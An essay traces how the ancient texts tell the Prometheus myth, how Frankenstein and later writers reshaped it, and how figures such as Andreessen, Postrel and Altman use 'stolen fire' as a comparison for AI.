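# Prometheus and Stolen Fire as a Comparison for Artificial Intelligence

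## What happens in the Greek story, and is the fire a blessing or a curse?

In Greek myth, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humans. Many people who write about artificial intelligence, including heads of AI companies, now describe it as stolen fire. The ancient authors disagree about why he took the fire and whether humans were better off for it, so the comparison's meaning depends on which version of the story the speaker has in mind.

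Prometheus is one of the Titans, the older gods overthrown by Zeus and the Olympians, together with those older gods' children. The Greeks took his name to mean "forethought". Most of his story comes from four surviving texts. Modern retellings tend to combine them, which hides how much they differ.

### The quarrel over the meat

Greeks who sacrificed an ox burned the bones for the gods and ate the meat themselves. Hesiod's *Theogony*, a poem of about 700 BC on the origins of the gods, explains how this odd custom began (lines 507–616), and fire enters the story almost as a side effect. During a dispute between gods and mortals at a place called Mekone, Prometheus divided a great ox into two portions. He hid the meat and fatty innards under the animal's stomach, covered the bare bones with shining fat, and invited Zeus to choose. Zeus took the fat-covered portion and was furious when he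 found the bones, although Hesiod insists that Zeus had seen through the trick from the start and was already planning harm to mortals.

Zeus's first act of revenge was to refuse humans fire. Prometheus stole it in a hollow fennel stalk, and Zeus saw it glowing among men. Humans had probably had fire before the quarrel. In *Works and Days*, Hesiod's second telling of the story, Prometheus steals fire "again", and the modern translations in Toronto Metropolitan University's *Prometheus & Pandora* have him stealing it back in one of Hesiod's poems and giving it back in the other. On this reading, he returns something Zeus had confiscated. No one in these passages learns a craft from the fire or rises out of savagery; those ideas come from later authors.

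Zeus then punished both Prometheus and men. He chained Prometheus, drove a shaft through his middle and sent an eagle to eat his immortal liver every day, and the liver grew back every night. Zeus eventually let Heracles, his son by a mortal woman, kill the eagle and end the torment because it added to Heracles' fame. To punish men, Zeus had Hephaestus, the smith god, mould a woman out of earth, and Athena dressed her in silver. In this poem the woman herself is the harm, and she has no name and opens no jar. All women descend from her, and Hesiod likens them to drones that eat what the bees bring in. He says a man who stays single suffers too, since he will grow old with nobody to look after him and his relatives will split up his property.

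Hesiod makes woman the punishment, and a retelling that softens this misreports him. Zarecki, in *Pandora and the Good Eris in Hesiod*, quotes the classicist M. L. West for the common scholarly opinion that the poet conceives her as "herself the final, unanswerable affliction" that Zeus laid on man. But Hesiod also introduces her as a "beautiful evil" given in return for a "good" (585), or a "blessing" in the older translation, and that good is fire. Even Hesiod, the author with the least sympathy for the theft, thinks fire is worth having, and his complaint is about the punishment Zeus imposed for it.

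### The woman and the jar

Hesiod uses the myth differently in *Works and Days*, a poem of advice to his brother Perses about farming and honest dealing. There it explains why people have to work. If the gods had not hidden the means of life, a single day's labour would feed a person for a year. Zeus hid them because Prometheus had deceived him, and he hid fire as well (42–50). When Prometheus stole it, Zeus told him that he had brought "a great plague to you yourself and to men that shall be", and laughed aloud.

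In Hugh Evelyn-White's old translation, the plague seems to be the fire. The version from Toronto Metropolitan University connects the disaster to the whole act, both stealing the fire and outwitting Zeus. The second reading fits the rest of the passage better, because people in it suffer from what Zeus sends in exchange for the fire, not from the fire itself.

This time several gods make the woman together. Hephaestus mixes earth and water and gives her a human voice, Athena is to teach her weaving, Aphrodite adds allure and painful longing, and Hermes gives her lies and a deceitful nature. Hermes names her Pandora because all the Olympians gave her something, then delivers her to Prometheus's brother Epimetheus, whose name means "afterthought". Prometheus has warned him to send back any gift from Zeus, but Epimetheus forgets, accepts her, and realizes his mistake only afterward.

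Until then men had lived without hard toil or sickness. Pandora lifted the lid of a great jar and let out countless miseries, which have wandered over land and sea ever since. Hesiod adds that diseases come silently because Zeus took away their voices. Only Hope stayed in the jar, stopped under the rim by the lid, as Zeus willed.

Several familiar details of the Pandora scene are not in Hesiod's poem. Oxford University Press' *Can interpretations of the Pandora myth tell us something about ourselves* (2021) points out that the vessel is a *pithos*, a storage jar five or six feet tall, which Pandora could hardly have carried. It became a "box" in 1508, when Erasmus of Rotterdam translated the Greek for "jar" with the Latin for "box". Hesiod doesn't explain where the jar came from or why she opened it. The verb he uses for what she did can mean anything from "devised" to "brought about", so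 her curiosity is a guess by later readers. Prospect's *Is Pandora's box really the origin of all evil* discusses a retelling by Haynes, who observes that one could just as well blame Zeus, Prometheus or Epimetheus. Zeus is the most responsible, since he ordered Pandora's creation.

Scholars have long argued over what it means that Hope stays in the jar. Part of the difficulty is the Greek word, *elpis*, which often means plain expectation, of bad things as much as of good, as Gravlee (2020) explains in *Hope in Ancient Greek Philosophy*. The jar can also be read in two ways. The miseries hurt people by getting out, so if Hope too can only affect people by getting out, she has been withheld from them, and human life is bleaker than it looks. If the jar is for storage, like a larder, Hope has stayed where people can reach her, and Zeus has left them a consolation. Hope may also have been one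 of the plagues, which would explain why she was in the jar with them. Zeus had promised men an evil that they would embrace gladly, which fits false hope, and later in the poem Hesiod criticizes the idle man who lives on empty hopes.

The paper *Why Does Hope Remain Inside Pandora's Jar* collects several proposed answers. Beall thinks the jar held benevolent guardian spirits, who abandoned mankind when it was opened. Walcot holds that the contents became evil only on release, so Hope, still inside, can be used for good or bad. Marquardt connects Hope with what Hesiod elsewhere calls the good kind of strife, the rivalry that gets people to work. Fraser considers the ambiguity intentional, and Gravlee thinks it is probably deliberate.

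A less flattering explanation is that two stories have become mixed. In a fable by Babrius, which Oxford University Press sets beside the myth, Zeus fills a jar with good things and leaves it with an unnamed person, who opens it. The good things fly off to the gods, and only Hope is left, promising people what they have lost. Hope's place in this jar makes sense because the jar held good things. If a poet changed the blessings to plagues but kept the ending, Hope would be left in a jar of plagues, which is the puzzle in Hesiod's version, whether or not he meant to create it.

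### The rebel's account

*Prometheus Bound* (translated 1926), a tragedy traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, leaves out the ox, the woman and the jar. It begins with the punishment. Power and Force, two servants of Zeus, make Hephaestus rivet Prometheus to a crag in Scythia, at the edge of the world. Hephaestus hates the job, even though the stolen fire was his, and says that anyone new to power is harsh. Zeus has only just taken the throne, with help from Prometheus, who had failed to persuade the other Titans that cunning would beat force.

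Prometheus's account of his crime (228–243) changes the moral of the story. He says that Zeus shared out privileges among the gods but ignored mortals, except to plan to destroy them and replace them with a new race. Only Prometheus opposed him. He does not explain how he saved them, but the essay *Revolutionary Prometheus* suggests that he is alluding to the great flood, from which he rescued Deucalion, the Greek counterpart of Noah. In Hesiod, humans would have kept their fire if Prometheus had not cheated, whereas in this version they would not have survived without him.

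The chorus, the daughters of Oceanus, ask Prometheus whether he went any further than that. He says he also stopped mortals from foreseeing their doom. When they ask what cure he found for this sickness, he replies that he planted "blind hopes" in mortals, which the chorus calls a great benefit. He then adds that he gave mortals fire, from which they will learn many arts (248–254).

The exchange is strange, because Prometheus is named for foresight yet treats it as a disease in others. *The Mortal Condition and "Blind Hopes" in the Prometheus Bound* offers a good explanation. Most scholars take the "doom" to be the time of one's death. Prometheus can bear his chains because he knows he will be released, but a mortal with the same foresight would see only death. People who cannot foresee their death start projects. Calling their hope blind means that it lacks definite knowledge of the outcome,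 not that it is foolish. Hesiod's Hope may have been similar. The French classicist Jean-Pierre Vernant, in a passage that appears in Aphelis' *Elpis une attente ambigue*, describes it as a both fearful and hopeful expectation about an uncertain future. But the playwright makes giving hope one of Prometheus's good deeds, whereas in Hesiod it comes in Zeus's jar.

Prometheus lists the rest of his gifts in a long speech (442–506). He says humans once lived in sunless caves like ants, and saw and heard without understanding. He taught them to build in brick and wood and to tell the seasons by the stars. He gave them numbers and letters. He yoked animals, harnessed horses to chariots and invented ships with sails. He showed humans how to mix medicines, interpret dreams and the flight of birds, and find bronze, iron, silver and gold in the ground. He concludes that every art mortals have comes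 from him. The Greek word for such an art is *technē*, craft or technical skill, and it is the root of "technology". Few of these arts need a flame. Fire matters in the play because it is a "teacher", and what was once something to cook with now stands for the whole of civilisation. Prometheus even boasts of teaching humans to burn thigh-bones wrapped in fat as a sacrifice, with no hint that the bones and fat were ever a trick.

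Nearly everything good that the audience hears about the theft comes from Prometheus himself, which is a reason to doubt that the fire is a plain blessing. The chorus pity him but tell him that he did wrong and honours mortals too much. They ask what help creatures who live for a day can give him in return. He admits that he erred willingly. He also concedes that for all his inventions he has no device to free himself, and that *technē* is far weaker than necessity (514). *Revolutionary Prometheus* finds him growing more like the tyrant Zeus as the play proceeds, increasingly stubborn and, towards the end, frighteningly reckless. That seems fair, though it is hard to prefer Zeus, who had planned to wipe out humanity.

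The play's authorship is uncertain. No one in antiquity doubted that Aeschylus, who died about 456 BC, wrote it. According to *Revolutionary Prometheus*, doubting this was a maverick position until 1977, when books by Mark Griffith and Oliver Taplin identified many features foreign to his style. Most of those who have studied the question now think a later writer composed it, most probably his son Euphorion. Manousakis, in *Michael Psellos on Prometheus Bound*, finds a hint of the same suspicion in an eleventh-century Byzantine scholar. The old attribution still has defenders. In *Prometheus Bound and Sophocles' Inachos*, Tsantsanoglou (2020) makes an ingenious argument for it that depends heavily on one word. A fragment of Sophocles praises a wise predecessor for a mocking name he gave to Hermes. The name occurs elsewhere only in this play, and Tsantsanoglou thinks Sophocles would have spoken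 this way of no tragedian but Aeschylus.

*Prometheus Bound* had a companion play, the lost *Prometheus Unbound*, which affects the story's meaning because it told how the quarrel between Prometheus and Zeus ended. Quotations from it survive, and Jobe (2024) translates them in *Aeschylus' Prometheus Unbound*. Zeus has by now released the other Titans, who visit Prometheus. He tells them that he longs for death, because an eagle eats his liver every third day. Heracles arrives, gets directions for his journey, prays to Apollo and shoots the eagle, and Prometheus greets him as the dearest son of his worst enemy. An ancient report adds that Prometheus agreed to wear a garland as atonement for the theft. Jobe supposes that Hermes then announced a pardon and that Prometheus in turn warned Zeus against a dangerous marriage, but no ancient source describes the conclusion. There may have been a third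 play, *Prometheus the Fire-Bringer*, of which at most one line remains, but Jobe guesses that it never existed.

If one author planned the plays together, the surviving play, *Prometheus Bound*, probably shows Zeus at his worst, before he learns mercy, and the sequence ends with both sides compromising. If somebody else wrote it later and modelled it on the *Unbound*, as *Revolutionary Prometheus* argues, there is less reason to interpret it in light of that reconciliation. Most later readers have known only the first half of the story and have seen Prometheus as a hero in chains.

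### Skill without justice

Plato's version of the story, in the *Protagoras*, has no tyrant or rebel. Protagoras, a professional teacher, tells it while trying to convince Socrates that virtue can be taught. He tells his listeners that he could give a reasoned argument, but that a fable would be more agreeable (320c).

The gods mould the first animals inside the earth. (In other versions, Prometheus himself makes humans out of clay.) They assign Prometheus and Epimetheus to equip each kind for survival, and Epimetheus begs to distribute the abilities himself and have his brother inspect the result. He balances what he gives out, so that slow animals get strength, weak ones get speed, small ones get wings or burrows, and species that others hunt have many young. He takes care that no kind will die out, but he uses up everything before he gets to humans. Prometheus finds them "naked, unshod,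 unbedded, unarmed" on the day they are due to come up into the light. To make up for his brother's mistake, he hurriedly steals the practical wisdom of Hephaestus and Athena from the workshop they share, together with fire, because the skill is useless without it.

The theft helps humans up to a point. They worship gods, develop speech, and make houses, clothes, shoes and beds. But they live scattered, and wild beasts kill them. When they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another, scatter again and begin to perish. They lack the art of living together, which Prometheus could not steal because it was in Zeus's citadel, behind terrible guards. Zeus, afraid that the race will die out, sends Hermes with two more gifts, *aidōs* (shame, or respect for others) and *dikē* (justice). Hermes asks whether to give them only to some people, as with the arts, where one doctor is enough for many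 patients. Zeus tells him to give them to everyone, because cities cannot exist if only a few have them, and says that anyone incapable of sharing in them must be put to death as a public pest (322d).

In Plato's fable, Zeus rescues the species he meant to exterminate in the tragedy, and *Revolutionary Prometheus* notes that Plato's Prometheus shows no influence from the play. Protagoras tells the fable to explain why the Athenians take advice on a craft only from experts but let any citizen speak about justice. He taught civic virtue, so he had an interest in the idea that everybody could acquire it. Unlike the other versions, his story shows that fire and *technē* can fail to keep people alive even when they bring no curse, because people also need justice, which, unlike skill, cannot belong to only a few specialists.

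| Text | Why Prometheus takes the fire | Who suffers | Is the theft approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesiod, *Theogony* | Zeus has withheld it after the trick over the meat | Prometheus, and men through the first woman | No, although fire itself is a good |
| Hesiod, *Works and Days* | Zeus has hidden it, along with an easy living | Humans, through Pandora and the jar; Zeus threatens Prometheus too | No; nobody escapes the will of Zeus |
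| Aeschylus (disputed), *Prometheus Bound* | He pities humans, whom Zeus means to destroy | Prometheus | By Prometheus; the chorus pity him but think he went too far |
| Plato, *Protagoras* | Epimetheus has left humans without defences | Humans, until Zeus sends justice; Prometheus stands trial | As a necessity, though not a sufficient one |

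## How did Prometheus become a warning about inventors?

In the Greek texts the fire itself hurts nobody, but the modern Prometheus is usually an inventor whose creation does the damage. This version draws heavily on another ancient story, in which Prometheus makes the human race, and on *Frankenstein*, in which Mary Shelley asked what duties a maker has to the thing he has made.

### The clay

Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (translated 1922), a Latin poem of about AD 8, gives two accounts of where humans came from and does not choose between them (1.76–88). Either an unknown god made them from divine seed, or Prometheus took earth so new that it still had something of heaven in it, mixed it with water and shaped it in the image of the gods. Humans got an upright face and can look at the stars, while other animals look at the ground. Prometheus steals nothing in this passage and is not punished.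 An older English verse translation, reprinted by Standard Ebooks, mentions "heavenly fire", but only in the unknown god's version. Later in the book, after a flood has drowned everyone except Prometheus's son Deucalion and his wife Pyrrha, Deucalion wishes he had his father's art of giving life to clay. Without it, the couple have to repopulate the world by throwing stones over their shoulders.

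The Greeks told the clay story too. At Panopeus in central Greece, the travel writer Pausanias saw two clay-coloured stones that people took for Prometheus's leftover clay, and he reports that they smelled like human skin. But in Hesiod, Pandora is the only person made from earth, and Prometheus has no part in making her.

Later writers combined the story of Prometheus making people from clay with the story of the stolen fire. In the version by Fulgentius, a Latin mythographer of late antiquity, Prometheus makes a lifeless man, and Minerva, the Roman Athena, carries Prometheus up to heaven. There he lights a stalk at the wheel of the Sun's chariot, and he brings the man to life by putting the flame to the man's chest. Piero di Cosimo painted this scene in about 1510. When Shakespeare's Othello is about to kill Desdemona, he says he does not know where to find the "Promethean heat" that could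 revive her.

In this combined story the fire is life, whereas earlier it was a tool for people who were already alive. Prometheus also becomes the maker of people who depend on him, rather than a thief who did strangers a favour.

### Franklin and the lightning

In the eighteenth century, Prometheus became a name for a living scientist, Benjamin Franklin. Franklin had proposed an experiment to show that lightning is electrical, and French researchers carried it out at Marly, near Paris, in May 1752. Möhring (2005) points out in *Eine Geschichte des Blitzableiters*, a history of the lightning rod, that Franklin was about 5,500 kilometres away in Philadelphia at the time. The comparison with Prometheus was easy to make because Franklin had found a way to bring fire down from the sky safely.

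In 1756 the philosopher Immanuel Kant called Benjamin Franklin *der Prometheus der neuern Zeiten*, "the Prometheus of modern times". He was not being very complimentary, though people often quote him as if he were. A Princeton University caption to a painting of Franklin, for example, refers to the heroic "New Prometheus" and credits the name to Kant and others. Kant's phrase comes near the end of *Continued observations on the earthquakes that have been experienced for some time*, the last of three essays he wrote after an earthquake destroyed Lisbon. Most of the essay refutes people who blamed the planets or the Moon, whose pull Kant calculated to be far too weak. He then turns to schemes for preventing such disasters. From Franklin, who wanted to disarm the thunder, to the man who wants to put out the fire in Vulcan's workshop, he writes, all these efforts show a boldness far greater than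 human ability, and they end by reminding man that he is only human, which is where he should have started.

Kant was half wrong, since lightning rods work. His is still an early use of the name Prometheus to warn inventors, although he warns them against overconfidence. He expects the inventor to fail and does not consider what might happen if the inventor succeeded.

The image of Franklin as a hero came mostly from other admirers. Kelleter (2008), in *Franklin and the Enlightenment*, quotes the French statesman Turgot's popular line that Franklin seized "the lightning from the sky, and the sceptre from tyrants". Turgot links science with rebellion, as *Prometheus Bound* does, though he doesn't name Prometheus.

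### Victor Frankenstein

Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein; or, the Modern Prometheus* anonymously in 1818, when she was twenty. She knew the myth from home, where her father, the philosopher William Godwin, had retold it in a children's book in 1806. She is unlikely to have taken her subtitle from an essay in a Königsberg weekly. According to Romantic Circles' *Modern Prometheus*, Godwin stressed the theft that freed humans from dependence on the gods, while his daughter's novel draws on every strand of the story. She also knew about Franklin's work. In the 1818 text, Victor Frankenstein's father explains electricity to him after lightning destroys an oak, and flies a kite on a wire to draw the "fluid" from the clouds. She cut the kite when she revised the book in 1831. Möhring ends her history of the lightning rod with this novel because it combines the electricity of lightning with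 the force of life.

Victor Frankenstein, a Genevan student at the University of Ingolstadt, discovers how to animate dead matter. He collects his materials from graves, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses, and makes the body eight feet tall because small parts would slow him down. While he works, he imagines a new species that will bless him as its creator and owe him more gratitude than any child owes a father. He doesn't consider where the creature will live or who will teach it to speak.

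In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein gives his creature "a spark of being" on a November night. When it opens its eyes, he runs out of the room. He falls asleep, has a nightmare and wakes to find "the miserable monster whom I had created" standing at his bed. It mutters, grins and stretches out a hand, and he runs away again. When he comes back the next day and finds it gone, he claps his hands for joy. He then falls ill for months and makes no attempt to find it.

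Victor flees because the creature's yellow skin, watery eyes and black lips horrify him, even though he had chosen its features to be beautiful. The creature has done nothing yet, and Victor has learned nothing new about what it might do. The essay *Book Review* (2026) calls his flight the one dazzling idea in a mediocre book, and describes a scientist who builds something huge and realizes within a second that he has made a terrible mistake. Most people remember the novel this way, but that reading gives Victor too much credit.

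The creature wanders into the forest, knowing nothing, and finds a fire that some beggars have left burning. The warmth delights him so much that he puts his hand into the embers, then pulls it out with a cry. He finds it strange "that the same cause should produce such opposite effects". By experimenting, he learns that wet wood will burn once it has dried near the heat, and that cooking improves nuts and roots but spoils berries. When he has to move on in search of food, he has to give up fire because he does not know how to light another.

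The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* has no Prometheus to give him fire or show him how to use it, so he learns that it burns by burning himself. A parent could have taught him this without the pain. He later burns down a cottage after the family who lived there have rejected him, and at the end of the book he promises to burn himself to death on a pyre in the Arctic.

### Was the fault in making him or in leaving him?

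Victor tells his story as a warning to Robert Walton, an explorer who rescued him from the ice while trying to reach the North Pole. He tells Walton to learn from his example "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", and how much happier a man is who believes that his native town is the world. If Victor is right, his crime was to make the creature at all. Mary Shelley gave this reading some support in her introduction to the 1831 edition, where she remembers first imagining Victor as a "pale student of unhallowed arts" and says that any attempt to imitate the Creator's work would have frightful effects.

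The creature's own account, which takes up much of the middle of the book, points to a different crime. He hides beside a cottage, secretly cuts firewood for the family and learns to speak and read by listening to their lessons. He reads *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's poem about the fall of Adam and Eve, and compares himself first to Adam and then to Satan. From papers in the coat he took when he left Ingolstadt, he learns who made him and how much he disgusted his maker. The family's blind father talks to him kindly, but when the others come home, the son beats him with a stick. Later he rescues a girl from drowning, and her companion shoots him. He kills no one until after this. His first victim is Victor's young brother William, whom he strangles on hearing the name Frankenstein. He plants evidence on a servant, Justine, and a court hangs her. Victor is certain she is innocent, but he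 doesn't tell the court about the creature because he thinks people would call him mad.

When Victor and the creature finally meet, on a glacier above Chamonix, the creature says, "I am malicious because I am miserable", and asks for a companion as ugly as himself. He promises that the two of them will go to South America and that no human will see them again. Victor admits that he feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were". He agrees and nearly finishes the second body on a remote island in Orkney, but then tears it apart in front of the creature. The creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and later Victor's bride, Elizabeth, on her wedding night, and Victor's father dies of grief.

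The order of events favours the second reading. The creature starts out gentle, and Victor has nearly two years to look for him before the first murder. Victor's warnings about knowledge are also less consistent than they first appear. When Walton's crew want to turn back from the ice, Victor calls them cowards, though Walton sensibly listens to them and goes home. On his deathbed, Victor says he does not find his past conduct blameable. He tells Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, but then takes it back because "another may succeed".

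Percy Bysshe Shelley, Mary's husband, also took the creature's side. In a review published in 1832, after his death, he gave the book's moral as "Treat a person ill, and he will become wicked."

But the creature is pleading his own case, much as Prometheus does in the Greek play, and Victor warns Walton that he is eloquent. He strangles a child and frames a servant for it, which many people just as miserable would never do, and standing over Victor's body he does not claim that his suffering excuses him. A bigger problem for the second reading is that other people reject him too. Nearly everyone who sees him screams, faints or attacks. Even if Victor had loved the creature and taught him about fire, he could not have given him a place among other people.

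Victor's refusal to make the creature a companion is the hardest part to judge. It is a second abandonment, and Clerval and Elizabeth die because of it. But it is also the first time Victor thinks ahead. He reasons that the female has promised nothing, that the two might hate each other, and that their children might become "a race of devils" and threaten everyone alive, though he does not think of making her infertile. He should have considered such risks before he made the first creature, and by now any choice he makes will hurt somebody.

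Victor's abandonment of the creature explains the murders better than his making of it does, but the two faults have a common cause. He planned in detail how to make a living being and gave no thought to what he would do once it was alive. He has the skill of Prometheus, but like Epimetheus in the Greek story, he understands only afterwards. The title page presents both maker and creature. The subtitle, *The Modern Prometheus*, refers to Victor, and beneath it are lines from *Paradise Lost* in which Adam complains to his own maker: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?"

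Mary Shelley also left Zeus out of her version. No god forbids Victor Frankenstein's work or punishes him for it, and all his suffering comes from his creation and how he treats it. This is her largest change to the myth, and it is why "Promethean" can now describe a danger that comes from the invention itself.

### Percy Shelley's happy ending

Percy Shelley began his own version, the verse drama *Prometheus Unbound*, about nine months after *Frankenstein* came out, and published it in 1820. He took the title from the lost Greek sequel in which Prometheus and Zeus apparently make peace, but he rejected that ending. In his preface he calls "reconciling the Champion with the Oppressor of mankind" feeble. In his play Jupiter, the Roman Zeus, falls from power, and Prometheus goes free without apologizing. Prometheus does take back the curse he once laid on Jupiter, because he no longer wants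 any living thing to suffer.

The gift does no harm in this version. Prometheus gives humans fire, tamed "like some beast of prey", among other things, and by the last act lightning is man's slave, as Franklin's admirers had hoped. Tyranny had made people miserable, and they had let it rule them. Once it is gone, they are equal and free, each "the king / Over himself", though they still face chance, death and change.

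*Book Review* contrasts Mary's pessimism about godlike knowledge with Percy's optimism. Their books do differ in that way, but Percy's review of *Frankenstein* makes the division less neat, because he read the novel as a story about cruelty, which is also the subject of his play. The books differ more clearly over where the danger lies. In Percy's play, Prometheus's gifts are safe once his oppressor is overthrown, but Victor has no oppressor whose overthrow would help him.

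### After the bomb

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders describes a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. His main example is the nuclear bomb. We can kill hundreds of thousands of people with one, he writes, but we cannot mourn them or feel remorse on that scale. Victor could have pictured the consequences of his work if he had tried, but Anders thinks that people who build such weapons may try and fail, so good intentions and a conscience will not be enough. He also writes of "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel beside their own machines. He noticed it in a friend who hid his hands behind his back at an exhibition of new technology, as if they were too clumsy to be seen there.

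*The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), by the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, opens with a Prometheus "finally unbound", to whom science gives unprecedented powers and the economy a restless drive. Percy Shelley had treated the unbinding as a happy ending, but Jonas wants people to restore some restraints voluntarily. He argues that because technology now affects people far away and not yet born, we have a moral obligation to work out its long-term effects and to make ourselves feel something about them. When forecasts disagree and humanity's survival is at stake, he says, we should give more weight to the bad one, because nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's existence. One objection is that people can imagine a catastrophe resulting from almost any invention, and sometimes from doing without it. Jonas partly addresses this by limiting the rule to the largest stakes,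 but people will disagree about which stakes those are.

The best-known Prometheus of the atomic age is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the first atomic bombs were built. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin called their 2005 biography of him *American Prometheus*, and Christopher Nolan based his 2023 film *Oppenheimer* on it. After the war Oppenheimer argued for international control of atomic energy and against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the US government took away his security clearance. *American Prometheus* compares him to Prometheus as much for this punishment as for the bomb. It compares the authorities to Zeus because they turned on Oppenheimer when he tried to control what he had given the world.

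Comparing Oppenheimer to Prometheus brings back the angry ruler whom Mary Shelley had left out. It also adds an inventor who, unlike Victor, tries to take responsibility but finds that the decision is no longer his. Oppenheimer stole nothing, however, since the government that punished him had ordered the bomb, paid for it and chosen to use it. Nolan's film opens with a caption in which Prometheus is "chained to a rock and tortured for eternity", although Hesiod's Zeus eventually relents. The US government annulled its 1954 decision against Oppenheimer in 2022, 55 years after his death.

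## Who compares AI to stolen fire, and what do they mean by it?

People can compare AI with fire without mentioning Prometheus. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, said in January 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and he has repeated the line since. He added that fire also kills people, and that humanity had to learn to overcome its drawbacks. Pichai leaves out the theft, the god who wanted to keep fire, and the punishment for handing it over, so he is only saying how much AI will matter, for good and ill.

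Most writers who compare AI to stolen fire agree that AI is the fire. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an essay in The California Tech, the student newspaper of the California Institute of Technology, states the usual view: "The Promethean fire of today is artificial intelligence." In the essay, Prometheus steals out of compassion but breaks the natural order by doing so. Writers agree much less about who plays the thief and who plays the god who wanted to keep the fire, and their choices depend largely on whom they trust with AI.

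### A story to get over

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, wants people to stop telling the story as a warning. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) traces the fear of AI to an old fear that "technology of our own creation will rise up and destroy us". In his account, Prometheus brought humans the destructive power of fire, and *technē* more generally, and the gods condemned him to perpetual torture for it. Mary Shelley updated the story in *Frankenstein*, and newspapers now illustrate it with the red-eyed robot from the *Terminator* films.

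Andreessen presumes that such stories evolved to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, since fire can burn down a city. But he complains that the myth leaves out how fire also kept people warm and safe, and that it stirs up emotion instead of analysis. He also argues that AI could not turn on anyone. He says it is code that people own and control, and that, like a toaster, it isn't alive and so has no goals.

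Andreessen divides the people who call for regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after two groups that favoured Prohibition in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the Bootleggers expect to make money from rules that shut out their competitors. Andreessen has money at stake too. Guzman (2023) notes in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that AI is central to many of the start-ups Andreessen invests in, and they would probably prefer fewer rules. This doesn't make him wrong, but if a financial motive counts against the Bootleggers, it counts against him as well.

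He returned to the myth four months later. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, says under the heading "Lies" that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator. Hagy (2023) reported this as a call to get past our fear of the myth. Academics who study technology were furious about the manifesto, according to one of them, Vinsel (2024), in *Why the Myth of Prometheus Haunts Talk of Technology?*

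Andreessen wants to be rid of Prometheus, but he sounds a lot like him. Later in the manifesto, he writes that humans no longer cower from the lightning bolt, because "the lightning works for us". Percy Shelley used the same image in the last act of *Prometheus Unbound*. Andreessen also says that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. He doesn't mention Zeus here, but anyone who keeps a life-saving technology from humans is acting as Zeus did when he withheld fire.

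Virginia Postrel, a former editor of the magazine *Reason*, likes technology as much as Andreessen does, but she thinks he has the story backwards. In her reply, *The Myth of Prometheus Is Not a Cautionary Tale*, she writes that Zeus punishes Prometheus for loving humankind. Prometheus stole fire to stop Zeus from wiping people out, knowing he would probably suffer for it. His suffering shows that Zeus is a tyrant, not that fire is dangerous. She adds that the Greeks honoured Prometheus and celebrated *technē*. She hopes that AI, "the latest Promethean gift", will help scholars read the library at Herculaneum, which Vesuvius buried in AD 79, and perhaps find the lost sequels to *Prometheus Bound* there.

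Grossberg wrote approvingly of her essay in *Who was Prometheus?*, a piece for the Libertarian Futurist Society. The society has its own reasons to like Prometheus, since its annual science fiction prize is called the Prometheus Award.

Postrel describes *Prometheus Bound* well, although she accepts Prometheus's own account and leaves out the chorus, who think he went too far. She is also right that the Greeks honoured him. The Athenians had an altar to Prometheus in the Academy, and the travel writer Pausanias describes a race from there to the city in which runners had to keep their torches burning to win.

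But Postrel writes about "the ancient myth" as if it had only one version. Hesiod tells it in both his poems as a cautionary tale whose moral is that nobody can escape the will of Zeus, and he shows Prometheus little gratitude.

Hesiod doesn't support Andreessen's reading either. He warns against trying to cheat Zeus, and the harm in his story comes from Pandora, whom Zeus sends as punishment for the theft of fire. In none of the four main Greek texts does the fire rise up against the people who use it. Postrel heard Andreessen say on a podcast that the myth focuses on fire as a weapon, but no human in those texts uses it as one, and the fiery weapon in *Prometheus Bound* is Zeus's lightning.

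The fear Andreessen describes is the one in *Frankenstein*, though he slightly misdescribes the novel. He says it is about developing "the technology for eternal life", which then tries to destroy us. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein gives life to dead matter, and his creature turns on him only after he abandons it. In a marginal note on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs says he is "pretty sure" Andreessen has never read the book.

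Andreessen brings up the myth to suggest that the fear of AI is an ancient superstition, which people felt long before they had any evidence. The Greek texts don't support that suggestion, though he could still be right about AI.

### The builder as Prometheus

In October 2026, *Vanity Fair* put Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at the top of its list of powerful people and published an interview with him. Yildirim (2026) reports on the interview in *Sam Altman Thinks He's the Prometheus of Silicon Valley*, though his remarks were milder than her headline. Asked how he would like history to remember him, Altman said it would be great if the history books left him out. He wanted OpenAI's work to have made AI something "that every person got hugely empowered with", and he compared it to fire or electricity. He said AI should be something people were given rather than something that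 happened to them.

The interviewer concluded that this figure was essentially Prometheus. Altman replied that it was "closer to that than other things you could come up with for sure". He had mentioned fire and a gift himself, much as Pichai might have done, but the interviewer introduced the thief, and Altman only half accepted the idea.

Altman did describe something like an Olympus, though. Many people in Silicon Valley, he said, "really believed only a small priesthood should get access to AI". This group would have acted as benevolent dictators, deciding how everyone else benefited. OpenAI thought that giving people this "superpower" would do far more good than harm. Altman doesn't name the priests in the passages Yildirim quotes. She mentions Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which gave its Mythos model only to selected government bodies and companies and released a weaker version, Fable,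 to the public.

Altman had made a similar argument in August, in a podcast interview that Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) ("Sam Altman's latest interview") summarises in Chinese. He warned that AI might become so capable that humans lose control of it, or that people might try so hard to prevent this that power ends up with a few companies, models or individuals. He thinks developers make AI safer by releasing it, reporting what goes wrong and correcting it, because they cannot work out all the social consequences in a laboratory. If he is right, a priesthood could not learn how to make the fire safe while keeping it to itself.

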